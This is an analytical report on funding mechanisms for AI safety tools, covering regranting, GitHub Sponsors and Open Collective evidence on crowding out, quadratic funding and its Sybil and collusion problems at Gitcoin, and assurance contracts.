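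Few specialists would have spent much time on a $2,500 request for a game, so this grant is a good example of what regranting can do. It is less clear how much the grant changed, because it would have paid for very little of Lin's time, and Lin might well have continued without it. Within a year, Lin was asking for $250,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an OpenAI grant programme later contributed.

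Both tools needed one funder to risk funding a small early request and then another with more money to keep them running. A funder who is good at the first may be poorly placed to do the second. Regrantors could find new tools and a large foundation could then take over the funding, but only if the foundation considers it part of its job to maintain tools that others found.

### Did a $143,000 grant grow 53-fold?

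Manifund's most striking evidence for regranting is its 2023 support for Timaeus, which studies how abilities develop inside a model during training. Four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 that August, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later in the year. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the organisation with the $160 million grant.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these donations as if they had bought shares in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's regrantors had given away in total up to then.

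The result depends heavily on the 20% of the credit given to Timaeus, which is a guess. The return would be about 13-fold if Timaeus deserved 5% of the credit and 133-fold if it deserved half. Manifund also counts the whole $160 million, although $52 million of it is conditional. Counting only the guaranteed $108 million reduces the return to 36-fold.

The comparison with a start-up also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' stakes when a company issues new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same proportion of itself every year. If that proportion were 20%, three more years of sales would have cut the early donors' stake almost in half, and the return would be about 27-fold.

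A more basic problem is that Manifund's method counts a later grant as a return, when it is a cost. If Coefficient Giving had paid Resolution $320 million for the same research, the method would give a return of more than 100-fold, but the world would be no safer. An investor in a company can sell shares to someone who expects profits from customers, but this method can give a high return even if nobody uses the research. The $32 million is useful evidence that a well-informed funder expects good work from the team, but it doesn't measure the work.

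Even if someone could measure the benefit of Timaeus's work, the first donors could not claim all of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave three times as much within a few months and might have supported Timaeus anyway. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, says the early money let the team start months sooner. The first donors, who gave $143,000, therefore probably deserve credit for the value of those months, plus any chance that the project would never have begun without them. Timaeus is also the best case among Manifund's more than 300 grants. A few big successes can justify many failures, but a fair estimate of the average return has to include the failures.

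Another Manifund grant is more convincing because other people use what it paid for. In January 2024 the regrantor Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants for about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. The questions became WMDP, which Manifund describes as the standard benchmark for researchers trying to remove such knowledge from AI models. A sponsor can test that claim by checking which papers use the benchmark, without knowing how much money anyone raised afterwards.

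## What sponsorship platforms pay and how the money changes the work

Foundations and regrantors mostly pay for tools that other people use. Sponsorship platforms collect money from the users, often a few dollars a month. They also publish a good deal of data about who receives the money, which has let researchers study how it affects a developer's work. One worry is crowding out, in which payment makes volunteers less willing to work for nothing, so a gift could leave a project no better off.

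### How the money reaches a project

GitHub Sponsors, which started in May 2019, puts a "Sponsor" button on the profile of any developer or organisation that signs up. GitHub accepts anyone who contributes to an open-source project and lives in a supported region, and it counts bug reports, documentation and mentoring as contributions. Recipients set the amounts, called tiers, and can ask for monthly or one-time payments. GitHub takes nothing from gifts by individuals. It charges organisations up to 6%, including 3% for credit card processing that they can avoid by paying by invoice.

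Many recipients offer perks. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists a mention in the project's documentation, priority help with a problem and an hour of consulting. A mention takes almost no effort, but the other two take up the maintainer's time. A sponsor who gives $5 a month gives $60 a year, and a single hour of help could easily be worth that much. Maintainers can probably leave out the time-consuming perks without losing many sponsors, because when *GitHub Sponsors* (Shimada, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) asked 180 sponsors why they gave, only one mentioned getting access to something.

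Patreon is a membership service for creators of all kinds. GitHub announced a partnership with Patreon in *Sponsors is expanding*. A Patreon page for open-source work normally belongs to one person, who receives the money and decides how to use it.

Open Collective gives the project itself a budget, and anyone can look up each gift and each payment. This suits a tool that several people maintain. But a group of volunteers usually isn't a legal entity, so it can't open a bank account or sign a contract. A fiscal sponsor (Open Collective calls it a fiscal host) can receive money on the project's behalf. If someone gives $100, the fiscal sponsor puts it in its own account, takes its fee and records the rest as the project's. It then pays contributors and hosting bills when the project asks. It also deals with tax, accounting and liability, according to Open Collective's *Double the Love!*, and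 the projects it serves in effect share the cost of one legal entity.

Open Source Collective, a non-profit that supports more than 2,500 projects, may be the largest of these arrangements for software. It charges 10%, which was once listed on each transaction as 5% for the platform and 5% for the fiscal sponsor (Irving, 2021, *Our fees aren't changing, but how we show them is*). The Linux Foundation offers a similar service, LFX Crowdfunding, with no fees until projects have raised $10 million through it (*About LFX Crowdfunding*). Developers can also have GitHub send their sponsorship money to a fiscal sponsor instead of their own account.

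Small projects can have trouble finding a fiscal sponsor. The foundation behind XMPP, a messaging standard, complained in *The XSF as a Fiscal Host* (XSF, 2021) that large fiscal sponsors had requirements most small XMPP projects could not meet, so it became a fiscal sponsor for its own field. An AI safety organisation that already has accountants could do the same for students' tools, and it would be better able than a general software charity to judge which ones are worth supporting.

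### Most recipients get very little

GitHub reported in 2026 that more than 280,000 sponsors had given over $100 million since 2019 to more than 70,000 people and organisations. That is an average of about $1,400 per recipient over seven years. The first $10 million took nearly two years to raise, while the most recent $10 million took five months.

A few large sponsors supply much of the money. In 2022, organisations provided nearly 40% of it, and their average sponsorship was worth nearly 15 times an individual's, which implies that they made only about 4% of sponsorships.

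The number of people receiving money at any one time is much smaller than 70,000. Hiltz and Ghaleb (2026), in *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships*, built a program that follows public links between sponsors and recipients. In 72 hours it found 7,343 accounts that only received money, 40,549 that only gave it and 1,256 that did both. These counts are rough because one-time gifts drop out of the public total once GitHub has processed them, and because the paper uses the same figure, 49,148, for the accounts in its sample and for everyone able to receive money. Sponsorships through GitHub have recently totaled about $2 million a month. Even if all of that went to the 8,599 recipients in the sample, they would average only about $230 a month each.

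Most sponsored developers get less than the average. Shimada and colleagues identified 3,697 individual developers who had sponsors in July 2021. Their median number of sponsors was two, and 36% had one, while the most popular developer had 1,342. Another 5,666 developers had signed up but had no sponsors.

Donations to projects are just as uneven. In *How to Not Get Rich*, Overney, Meinicke and colleagues (2020) searched nearly 78 million GitHub repositories (folders that hold a project's code) and found 25,885 that asked for donations in May 2019. They then examined 817 projects from npm, a collection of JavaScript packages, that used Patreon or Open Collective. Over nine months, the median project received $55, the mean was $6,108 and the largest total was $589,382. Only 5% received more than $1,000 a month, roughly the American poverty line for one person at the time. Among all GitHub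 projects that used the two platforms, 10% received more than that amount.

Some people make a living from sponsorship. Caleb Porzio, who makes the web development tools Livewire and Alpine.js, had 1,314 sponsors in August 2021 and told GitHub that sponsorship made it possible to leave a job and work on the tools full-time. For almost everyone else, sponsorship at most supplements other income.

Being useful doesn't guarantee sponsors. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) examined which developers received the most sponsorships. A developer's number of GitHub followers accounted for about 65% of the variation that its model could explain, and the number of other projects that relied on the developer's main project accounted for almost none. Yet 85% of the sponsors who answered the accompanying survey said they preferred to support developers whose projects they benefited from. Both findings can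 be true if sponsors choose among the developers they have heard of, since a programmer who relies on 200 packages may know who made only three of them.

### The prospect of money and the money itself

The best-known study of how sponsorship affects output has two parts with very different results. In the first, Conti and colleagues used records of about 100,000 people to compare developers who joined GitHub Sponsors with randomly chosen developers who did not. Those who joined were already more active, so the researchers gave extra weight to people in each group who resembled those in the other. After the programme opened, members created 54% more new repositories than expected from non-members' activity. They also made more commits (saved batches of code changes) and opened more issues (public reports of problems).

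Joining the programme brings no money by itself, and only about a third of individual members had received a sponsorship by June 2022. Conti and colleagues think members worked harder to attract sponsors. The increase in projects included ones that later became popular as well as ones that nobody copied or bookmarked, so members do not seem to have simply padded their profiles.

The second part compared members who received a first sponsorship with members who never did. Sponsored members created more new repositories in the month of their first sponsorship and fewer afterwards, for an average fall of 16%. They also opened fewer issues, but their commits did not change detectably. These figures come from the November 2023 version of the working paper, and NBER's *Open-Source Software Creators* (2024) repeats them.

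Conti and colleagues interpret the fall as crowding out. They draw on a theory in which a developer who wrote code for fun may infer from an offer of money that the work is unpleasant, or that the sponsor doubts anyone would do it otherwise. To check whether the payments were too small, they used a temporary offer under which GitHub matched each member's first $5,000 in sponsorships for a year. When the matching ended, a sponsored developer's sponsorship income roughly halved, but output did not fall further. This is a weak test of what a salary would do, because most of these developers went from one small sum to a smaller one.

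A less gloomy explanation is that sponsors usually pay for a project that already exists, so the developer spends more time on it and starts fewer new ones. Medappa, Tunc and Li found evidence for this in their 2023 working paper, *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*. They followed developers active on both GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and compared their work before and after GitHub listed them for funding. Maintenance work, such as reviewing other people's proposed changes, increased. Creative work, measured by the changes developers proposed themselves, stayed about the same overall but fell among those most involved in the open-source community.

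The same developers asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow. This is a real loss, and a shift towards upkeep explains only part of it, because answering users' questions is itself a kind of upkeep. The developers seem to have moved their effort to the site where sponsors could see it. If the maintainer of an interpretability library did this, the code might improve while newcomers found the library harder to learn.

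### Many projects do not spend what they receive

Studies of projects find even less effect than studies of individual developers. Overney and colleagues followed about 340 projects for nine months before and after their first donation. Commits had been rising slowly beforehand, did not jump when the donation arrived, and then began to decline. The time projects took to close reported problems dropped just after the first donation, then kept lengthening at the same rate as before. Projects that raised more money were somewhat more active, but only 16 received more than $1,000 during the nine months, so the study provides little evidence about larger gifts.

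Part of the explanation is that projects often leave donations unspent. Of 540 projects on Open Collective, 64% had spent less than a quarter of their donations and only 11% had spent more than three quarters. Projects with more money were less likely to save it, but even among those receiving over $1,000 a month, 37% had spent less than a quarter. Overney and colleagues suggest that some maintainers were waiting for a large expense and others felt uncomfortable paying themselves.

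Another likely reason is that volunteers are short of time more than money. In the survey for *Who, What, Why and How?*, 62% of the people seeking sponsorship worked as developers in industry and only 17% were full-time independent developers. Someone with a full-time job can't easily free up ten hours because they received $500. Two months' salary might let the same person take leave and finish a difficult piece of work.

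In their 2026 report *An Analysis of Funding and Its Impact on Development Activities*, Kimura, Nourry and Higo studied Open Collective's payment records in more detail. The median gift was $5 and the median payment out was $200. They used an AI model to sort payments by purpose, and in a sample of 2,163, development accounted for 44.5% of the money. Hosting and subscriptions made up 29% of the payments but less than 3% of the money. Another 39% of the money went on a few large payments whose purpose was unclear from the records, so donors can't always tell from a public ledger what their gifts paid for.

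The money mostly went to people already doing the work. Kimura and colleagues matched 456 recipients of development payments to contributors on GitHub. Of these, 87.5% had made commits to the project in the year before their first payment, and only 3.5% started afterwards. Among those already contributing, the number who made fewer commits in the year after their first payment was nearly twice the number who made more.

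How projects spent their money seemed to affect their activity. Kimura and colleagues divided 641 projects into thirds by the share of spending that went to development, and compared each project's commits in the year before it joined Open Collective with those in the year after. Commits fell by 18.2% in the bottom third and 3.6% in the middle third, and rose by 6.1% in the top third. Only the difference between the top and bottom thirds was statistically clear. At least half of the projects had no spending that the researchers could confidently classify as development.

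### Why the results differ

The studies measured different events and different kinds of work.

| Study | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conti and colleagues | GitHub Sponsors opened | 54% more new repositories among members |
| Conti and colleagues | First sponsorship | 16% fewer new repositories, fewer issues, commits unchanged |
| Medappa and colleagues | GitHub listed the developer for funding | More maintenance, creation unchanged, fewer answers elsewhere |
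| *Who, What, Why and How?* | First sponsorship | Tiny rise in commits within 15 days, then a slow decline |
| Overney and colleagues | First donation | Rising commits began to fall, problems closed faster for a while |
| Kimura and colleagues | Project joined Open Collective | Fewer commits, except where most spending went to development |

The most plausible account is that the chance of money encourages developers to do more visible work, and that receiving it shifts their effort towards projects they already have. The total amount of coding changes little because the sums are so small. The median npm project received $55 in nine months, which at $50 an hour would buy just over an hour's work, too little for any study to detect in a count of commits.

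Small gifts may still encourage people. *Who, What, Why and How?* surveyed people seeking sponsorship, and half of the 467 who responded said it motivated them a great deal or fully, although only 21% were satisfied with the income. Fewer than 8% of those invited took part, and people who cared about sponsorship were probably more likely to answer. Shimada and colleagues found less enthusiasm when they asked developers an open question about how sponsors had affected them and their projects. Of 177 developers with sponsors, 74 reported no effect, 65 mentioned motivation and 18 said that their projects had improved. For one developer, the motivation included guilt about leaving bug reports unanswered after accepting money, even though the sponsorship terms promised no extra work.

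Two findings in the table are hard to reconcile. Conti and colleagues found that members created much more after the programme opened, while Medappa and colleagues found that creation stayed the same after a developer's listing. One study counted new repositories, which are often new projects, and the other counted proposed changes, which usually improve existing ones. The difference may also be due to self-selection into the programme.

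Conti and colleagues did not know when each member joined, so they treated everyone who had joined by June 2022 as a member from May 2019. Suppose a developer started several successful projects in 2020 and joined in 2021 because users were offering to pay. They would count the 2020 projects as an effect of the programme, when the projects were the reason the developer joined. Matching people on their 2018 activity doesn't remove this problem, because nobody could tell in 2018 whose work was about to succeed. The 54% is therefore probably too high, though there is no good way to tell by how much.

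Selection can also make money look useless or harmful. Kimura and colleagues found that median commits rose until a project joined Open Collective and dropped sharply afterwards. Suppose a project that normally makes 20 commits a month joins during a burst of 40. If donations keep it at 25 after the burst, instead of the usual 20, they have helped, but commits are still 15 lower than in the month it joined. Conti and colleagues think this can't explain the 16% fall they found, because developers who received sponsorship showed no unusual rise beforehand. That makes their second result more convincing than the before-and-after comparisons, although a sponsor might still choose a developer just as a project matures and needs fewer new repositories.

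Shimada and colleagues found that developers with sponsors had contributed to a median of 22 fairly popular repositories, compared with 9 for those who had signed up but found no sponsor and 1 for other developers. Sponsors pick active people, so a difference in output between these groups is weak evidence of what the money did. None of these researchers assigned money at random. A foundation could do so fairly cheaply by finding 200 maintainers whose tools it would be happy to support, offering $5,000 to 100 of them by lottery, and checking a year later which tools still worked with current models.

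### When small gifts could backfire

Crowding out harms a project only if the project loses more unpaid work than the money buys. Suppose a maintainer gives a tool five unpaid hours a week and would charge $50 for an extra hour. A gift of $25 a week buys half an hour. If the maintainer then gives one fewer unpaid hour because the work feels like a badly paid job, the tool loses half an hour a week. A grant of $1,000 a week buys 20 hours, so the tool gains 15 hours a week even if the maintainer stops all unpaid work.

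The danger is therefore greatest for small regular payments, which are mostly what these platforms provide. Overney and colleagues cite research on volunteering which found that paying people a little can be worse than paying them nothing. Volunteers may also object when someone else is paid for similar work, and users who have paid may expect faster help.

The evidence for crowding out in open source is mixed at best. In the study by Conti and colleagues, commits did not fall after a first sponsorship, although the strongest version of the theory predicts a fall in total effort. Crowding out is more likely to reduce how often people report problems and answer questions, since they mostly do these things out of goodwill. Some developers also avoid the problem by not signing up for sponsorship. In *Who, What, Why and How?*, 38% of the developers who had not signed up said that they did not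 contribute for money.

A sponsor who wants to reduce the risk that payment will make volunteers enjoy their work less could pay for tasks they already dislike, such as updating old code for new models. The finding that sponsorship increased maintenance but left creation unchanged fits this, and Medappa and colleagues conclude that sponsorship is a good way to encourage maintenance.

### What this means for safety tools

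Researchers get more credit for new tools than for upkeep, so many safety tools would benefit if developers started fewer projects and maintained more of them. If sponsorship money led an author to repair an existing interpretability library instead of publishing a second one, the library's users would probably be better off, even though a study that counted new repositories would record a loss.

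Such a library could expect little money from sponsorship. The library in the example costs $120,000 a year and has 500 teams using it. If one team in ten gave $5 a month, it would raise $3,000 a year, or 2.5% of the cost. To cover the whole cost, all 500 teams would have to give $20 a month, but 200 of them value the library at only $200 a year, less than the $240 they would pay. Many users of safety tools are students or independent researchers with no budget.

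Three companies that each gave $2,000 a month would raise $72,000 a year for the library, more than its individual users are ever likely to give together. Companies already supply a large share of the money on GitHub Sponsors, and developers of AI models use open safety tools in their own work. But each of the three would have a reason to let the other two pay. A company might also want influence over what the maintainer works on, which would be awkward if the tool tests that company's models.

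Typical sponsorships are much smaller than grants. A regrantor gave TransformerLens $13,000 through Manifund, more than 200 times what the median npm project in Overney and colleagues' study received in nine months. The grant also paid for a definite block of work, which $5 gifts can't do unless the maintainer saves them up for years. Sponsorship platforms seem better suited to paying hosting bills, giving maintainers some encouragement, or showing a foundation which tools people like enough to pay for.

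Sponsorship measures gratitude from people who know they have benefited, but much of the benefit of a safety tool goes to people who never hear of it. If a test leads a company to fix a dangerous fault before releasing a model, the people the fault would have harmed don't know there is anyone to thank. Some outsiders might still give on principle. Shimada and colleagues found that 37% of the sponsors who were not seeking money themselves had contributed to none of the 1.2 million repositories in the study, so the platforms do reach people who are not active programmers. But those sponsors have to find the project first. *Who, What, Why and How?* reports that half of those seeking sponsorship complained that potential sponsors had trouble finding them.

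Some newer schemes fund tools that other software depends on, whether or not users notice them. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) describes two. Tidelift sells subscriptions to companies and shares the revenue among the packages their software depends on, and Ecosyste.ms directs sponsorship to projects that many others reuse. This would help a library used by hundreds of other projects, but it would do almost nothing for a test that only three laboratories run, however many people the test protects.

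## Whether matching formulas and conditional pledges overcome free-riding

Economists have designed several rules that give people more reason to pay for a public good instead of free-riding. Some add a sponsor's money to each gift. Some refund the gift if too few people contribute, and others pay for work only after it has proved useful.

### How quadratic funding works

The simplest rule is a flat match, such as GitHub's early offer to double sponsorships. Each of the nine laboratories values G thousand dollars of research at 20√G thousand dollars. Acting separately, they fund $100,000 of research, but $8.1 million would maximize their combined net benefit. If a sponsor doubled every gift, total funding would reach $400,000. If it added $8 to every $1, total funding would reach $8.1 million, but the sponsor could choose that rate only if it knew that nine laboratories would benefit equally.

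Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a formula that works out the rate from the gifts themselves. If donor i gives c_i, the project receives

F = (Σ√c_i)².

A single donor who gives $100 gets no match, because squaring the square root of 100 gives 100. Two donors who give $100 each produce a total of (10 + 10)² = $400, so the sponsor adds $200. A hundred donors who give $1 each produce a total of $10,000, of which the sponsor supplies $9,900. The formula favours many small gifts because free-riding is worst when many people each benefit a little.

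For one of the nine laboratories, the benefit of the research is 20√F, which is 20 times the sum of everyone's square roots. Its own gift of c thousand dollars therefore adds

20√c − c

to its net gain, whatever the others give. This is largest when √c = 10, so each laboratory gives $100,000. The project receives (9 × 10)² = 8,100, or $8.1 million, which is exactly the optimum. The laboratories have paid $900,000 of it and the matching fund must find the other $7.2 million.

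At that point, another dollar from any one laboratory brings the project $9. The laboratory values each extra dollar of research at only a ninth of a dollar, so it gets a dollar of benefit for the dollar it gives. Buterin and colleagues prove this for donors with different preferences. Each donor keeps giving until its marginal benefit equals the square root of its contribution divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions. These fractions add up to 1, so the marginal benefits do too, which is Samuelson's condition. The sponsor doesn't need to know how much each donor values the research.

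### Who finds the other $7.2 million

The proof assumes that the matching money is available, and the match is most of the total. If the sponsor had given the project $7.2 million outright, no laboratory would have added anything. The formula therefore raised a worthwhile additional $900,000, but it still needed a sponsor to provide the first $7.2 million.

*Some thoughts on quadratic funding* objects to using the formula in philanthropy mainly because the match has to supply most of the money. With ten donors giving equal amounts, the match supplies 90%, and its share rises towards 100% as more people give. The formula helps a funder who already has the money find out what people want it spent on. The essay concludes that a charity hoping to attract more donations should use something else.

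A government could tax the laboratories to pay for the match. But if each laboratory took into account its ninth of the bill, it would give only about $28,000, and total spending would be about $2.3 million, still 23 times what the laboratories would fund separately. Buterin and colleagues find a similar shortfall in large populations, and expect it to disappear when a philanthropist pays, because donors then have no reason to worry about the cost.

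Philanthropists have limits too, so Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only a fraction α of the full match:

F = α(Σ√c_i)² + (1 − α)Σc_i.

With $2 million to spend, the sponsor of the nine laboratories could set α at one half. Each laboratory would then give about $56,000, and the project would receive $2.5 million. In practice, a sponsor doesn't know α in advance, because it depends on how many people give and how much. Platforms generally collect the gifts first, then reduce every project's match to fit the pool.

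### What else the proof assumes

The proof assumes that donors know one another's preferences. *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (Freitas and Maldonado, 2022) shows that without this knowledge the formula gives the right total only in special cases. The nine laboratories are one such case, because with square-root benefits each laboratory's best gift doesn't depend on what the others give. In general it does, and donors who have to guess will give too much or too little. The formula also fails whenever a donor is unsure whether the project deserves any money, which must be common in exploratory safety research.

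The calculations are hard even for a donor who has all the information. Under quadratic funding, a project receives $1 million if 1,000 people each give $1, and more than $800 extra if one of them gives $2 instead. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* predicts that most donors will ignore such calculations and give whatever feels right, in which case the proof no longer applies.

The formula also counts only people who give, and most of the people an unsafe model would harm are not on the platform. Quadratic funding could therefore raise the right amount for research if only nine laboratories benefited from it, but far too little once everyone else is counted. Among those who do give, a company with a large budget has more influence than a student who needs the tool just as much. Buterin and colleagues set this aside by assuming that society has already distributed wealth fairly.

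### One person with a hundred accounts

Because the formula rewards the number of donors, it also rewards pretending to be several people. If someone gives $100 from one account, the project receives $100, but if they split the $100 over 100 accounts, it receives $10,000. A donor who owns the project would make a profit of $9,900. Computer security researchers call this kind of fraud a Sybil attack.

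Shrinking the match helps less than Buterin and colleagues suggest. They calculate that when α is one tenth, a fraudster needs more than ten accounts to profit, and that 20 accounts would turn $20 into $40. But their calculation leaves out the unmatched part of each gift, which the project also receives. Under their full formula, 20 accounts turn $20 into $58, and even two accounts make a small profit.

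Real donors can do the same thing by agreeing to act together. If the nine laboratories chose their gifts jointly, each would give $8.1 million and the formula would set research funding at $656 million, 81 times the optimum. They would be spending the sponsor's money on research worth far less than it cost. But such agreements are fragile if nobody enforces them. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 conspirators who each put in $1,000, collect $1 million from a scaled-down match and share it equally. A member who secretly pays nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of the proceeds.

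Laboratories that share an interest in one tool can distort the result without a secret agreement if they care about one another's work. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the formula overspends on a project when its donors value the benefit to other people as well as to themselves. When the pool is fixed, the extra money comes from other projects.

### What happened at Gitcoin

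Most of the evidence comes from Gitcoin, a grants platform that has used quadratic funding since 2018, largely for open-source software connected to the Ethereum blockchain. Foundations and companies supply a matching pool, volunteers and staff vet the projects, and anyone can donate in rounds that last a few weeks.

The matching pools were much too small to pay what the formula required. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) studied two rounds from late 2020 that lasted 19 and 16 days. In the main categories, the required match exceeded the pool in under four days. After that, each new donation mostly moved matching money from one project to another. When sponsors unexpectedly enlarged the pool by 25% during one round, donors did not give more, probably because the pool was still far short of what the formula required.

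Pasquini also found signs of mutual favours. For every ten gifts that members of a project team made to other projects, at least two came back from the teams they had supported. Some of these people may have admired each other's work, but trading gifts is profitable even when the pool has run short, so one would expect the same pattern from deals.

False accounts were a bigger problem. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates that they made up 6.4% of users in round 11 and 22.1% in round 14, when the platform flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors. Many of the people behind them hoped that projects would later give free digital tokens to their donors. They weren't after the matching money, but their gifts still distorted the match.

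The estimate for round 14 implies about 9,900 false accounts, so even if Gitcoin caught every one, it also kept about 6,000 genuine donors from affecting the match. It had cut manual checks from 12,000 accounts to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000 but made its software less accurate. These figures are rough. For round 12, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) puts the share of false accounts at either 16.4% or 26.3%, depending on whether the count includes accounts that Gitcoin had already barred from affecting the match.

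Gitcoin also gave more weight to donors who proved their identity, for instance by linking other accounts. This puts off some honest people who don't want the trouble, and it doesn't stop real people from coordinating.

Buterin proposed a defence against coordination in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. The match in the original formula is a sum over pairs of donors, and each pair adds 2√(c_i c_j). The new version multiplies this by

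M / (M + T),

where T measures how much the two donors have given to the same projects and M is a number that the platform chooses. If M is $100 and two conspirators each put $10,000 into their own project, they get a match of $198 instead of $20,000. However much they put in, the match stays below $200.

Limiting the match for each pair of donors works well against two people with a lot of money, but not against one person with many accounts. If someone splits $100 over 100 accounts, each account gives only $1, so the limit barely reduces the match, from $9,900 to about $9,800. A platform would still have to check identities or set the limit, M, so low that it also penalised ordinary donors.

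Miller and colleagues replaced pairs of people with pairs of groups. A project gets matching money only when donors from different groups support it. Gitcoin knew little about its donors' social lives, so it treated the people who gave to each project as a group. Of the 38 rounds after the change, 32 used the new formula or blended it with the old one, and these paid out about $4 million.

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers, who all thought the new formula distributed money better. Six had complained that the old one favoured popular or well-marketed projects. But half worried that people now had less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed a larger match. One pointed out that donors who independently reach the same good judgement look like a clique and lose influence. Interpretability researchers would have this problem, because many rely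 on the same few libraries. The study measured managers' opinions of the results, not what the projects achieved, and Weyl helped to invent both formulas.

RadicalxChange's *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* reports that neither the pairwise formula nor an earlier group-based one meets the paper's technical definition of collusion resistance. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* still lists as an open question how to protect robustly against collusion without placing an unreasonable burden on honest users.

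Donations have meanwhile declined. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, written by a platform that ran part of the latest of these rounds, gives the following figures.

| Round | Matching pool | Donations | Donors | Donated per $1 of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | 28,190 | $0.19 |
| April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | $0.16 |
| October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | $0.12 |

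The number of eligible projects also fell from 496 to 64, and some donors may not have followed the move to another platform, so the formula may not have caused the decline. Still, sponsors paid at least five times as much as the donors whose opinions they were collecting.

Gitcoin no longer relies on quadratic funding alone, and in late 2025 it used six methods to distribute about $1.8 million. *Mapping Problems to Capital*, an analysis of that round, concludes that quadratic funding doesn't reliably pay for critical work when the benefits are distant or hard to explain. The benefits of maintaining a safety library are largely of this kind.

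### A plan to fund AI safety research from insurance fees

The AI companies that use safety research could fund the missing subsidy. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that governments require developers of the largest models to join a public insurance programme for catastrophes too big for private insurers. For each training run, a developer would pay a fee that rises with the estimated risk.

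The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To discourage lying, it would pay people for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. A developer would still be tempted to understate the danger to lower its own fee, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting that fee.

Part of the money would then go to safety research through quadratic funding. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would give to the ones they wanted, and the government would top up the gifts according to the formula. Developers would have a reason to give, since research that made their models safer would lower their fees. Because the fees would reflect the harm an accident could do to the public, they would also partly account for the bystanders whom quadratic funding leaves out.

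The proposal's obvious weak point is the small number of developers. Governments could check the identities of a handful of companies much more easily than Gitcoin can check 45,000 accounts. But those companies know each other, already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, and would find it easy to trade gifts. Trout says the scheme would need defences against this and that quadratic funding needs more testing. Trout fairly cites Pasquini's study as consistent with the theory, but under the theory it confirms, the pool runs out early and participants have a motive to trade favours.

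A government that had the fees could instead let specialists distribute the money. Quadratic funding would be better only if developers know more than specialists about which research would help and honestly reveal what they know through their gifts.

### Pledges that count only if enough people join

Some projects are useless until they are finished. Suppose an upgrade to a library costs $54,000, and each of nine laboratories would gain $10,000 from it. A laboratory that pays its $6,000 share early may lose the money if the others don't pay theirs. An assurance contract removes this risk. As *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) defines it, people pledge money towards a public good, but they pay and the project goes ahead only if the pledges reach a set threshold.

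If the upgrade requires all nine signatures, no laboratory can free-ride, since a refusal stops the project. But a laboratory that expects someone else to refuse has no reason to bother signing, and all nine may wait for each other. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok suggested adding a bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who signed if the project fails. He called this a dominant assurance contract. With a bonus of $500, a laboratory faces these choices:

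| The other eight laboratories | If it signs | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | Gains $4,000 | Gains nothing |
| At least one refuses | Gains $500 | Gains nothing |

Signing is better in both cases, so all nine should sign. The upgrade then goes ahead, and the organiser never pays the bonus. Unlike quadratic funding, this scheme needs no outside subsidy as long as the organiser has judged the project correctly.

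If one laboratory values the upgrade at only $3,000, it would lose $3,000 by signing along with the others, so it may refuse. The organiser then owes the other eight $4,000. If a library has 500 users, the organiser also can't demand that all of them sign. If 400 signatures are enough, a team that expects 400 others to sign can get the upgrade for nothing.

Buterin and colleagues also object that Tabarrok's result depends on a project whose value jumps at one exact level of funding. They argue that if the value rises smoothly, even steeply, the result no longer holds and the project can end up with far too little funding. A maintainer who wanted $54,000 and received pledges of $50,000 could probably do most of the work and would be tempted to accept them. Laboratories that expected this would pledge less.

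Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas reported in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021) that, in laboratory experiments, refund bonuses could raise the share of campaigns that succeeded by half or more. Offering them only to people who pledged early worked as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less. The participants played for modest sums, and the experimenters assigned their values, whereas an organiser raising money for a real safety tool would have to guess what it was worth to each user.

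Later designs address some of these problems. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes one that replaces the bonus with securities, which are worth more to people who pledge sooner, so nobody gains by waiting. Another design lets opponents pledge against a project, which goes ahead only if its supporters value it at least as much as its opponents dislike it. This design could matter for research with capability spillovers.

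Conditional pledges can also cover behaviour. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, consider a pledge by AI companies to donate part of any enormous future profits, binding only if all their competitors sign too. In their model, companies race to build a very powerful system and can go faster by cutting back on safety. Sharing the profits makes coming first less important, so the companies take more care.

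Suppose the leading company is 0.3 ahead on the model's scale of capability, and each company regards a rival's victory as 60% as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses a level of safety that gives a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. If all the companies have promised half of the winnings to causes they like fairly well (20% as bad as a disaster, in the model's terms), the leader chooses a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and both the winner and the losers are better off than without the promise. The model leaves out the difficulty of enforcing the promise against a company that has just become extremely powerful, though Bova and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

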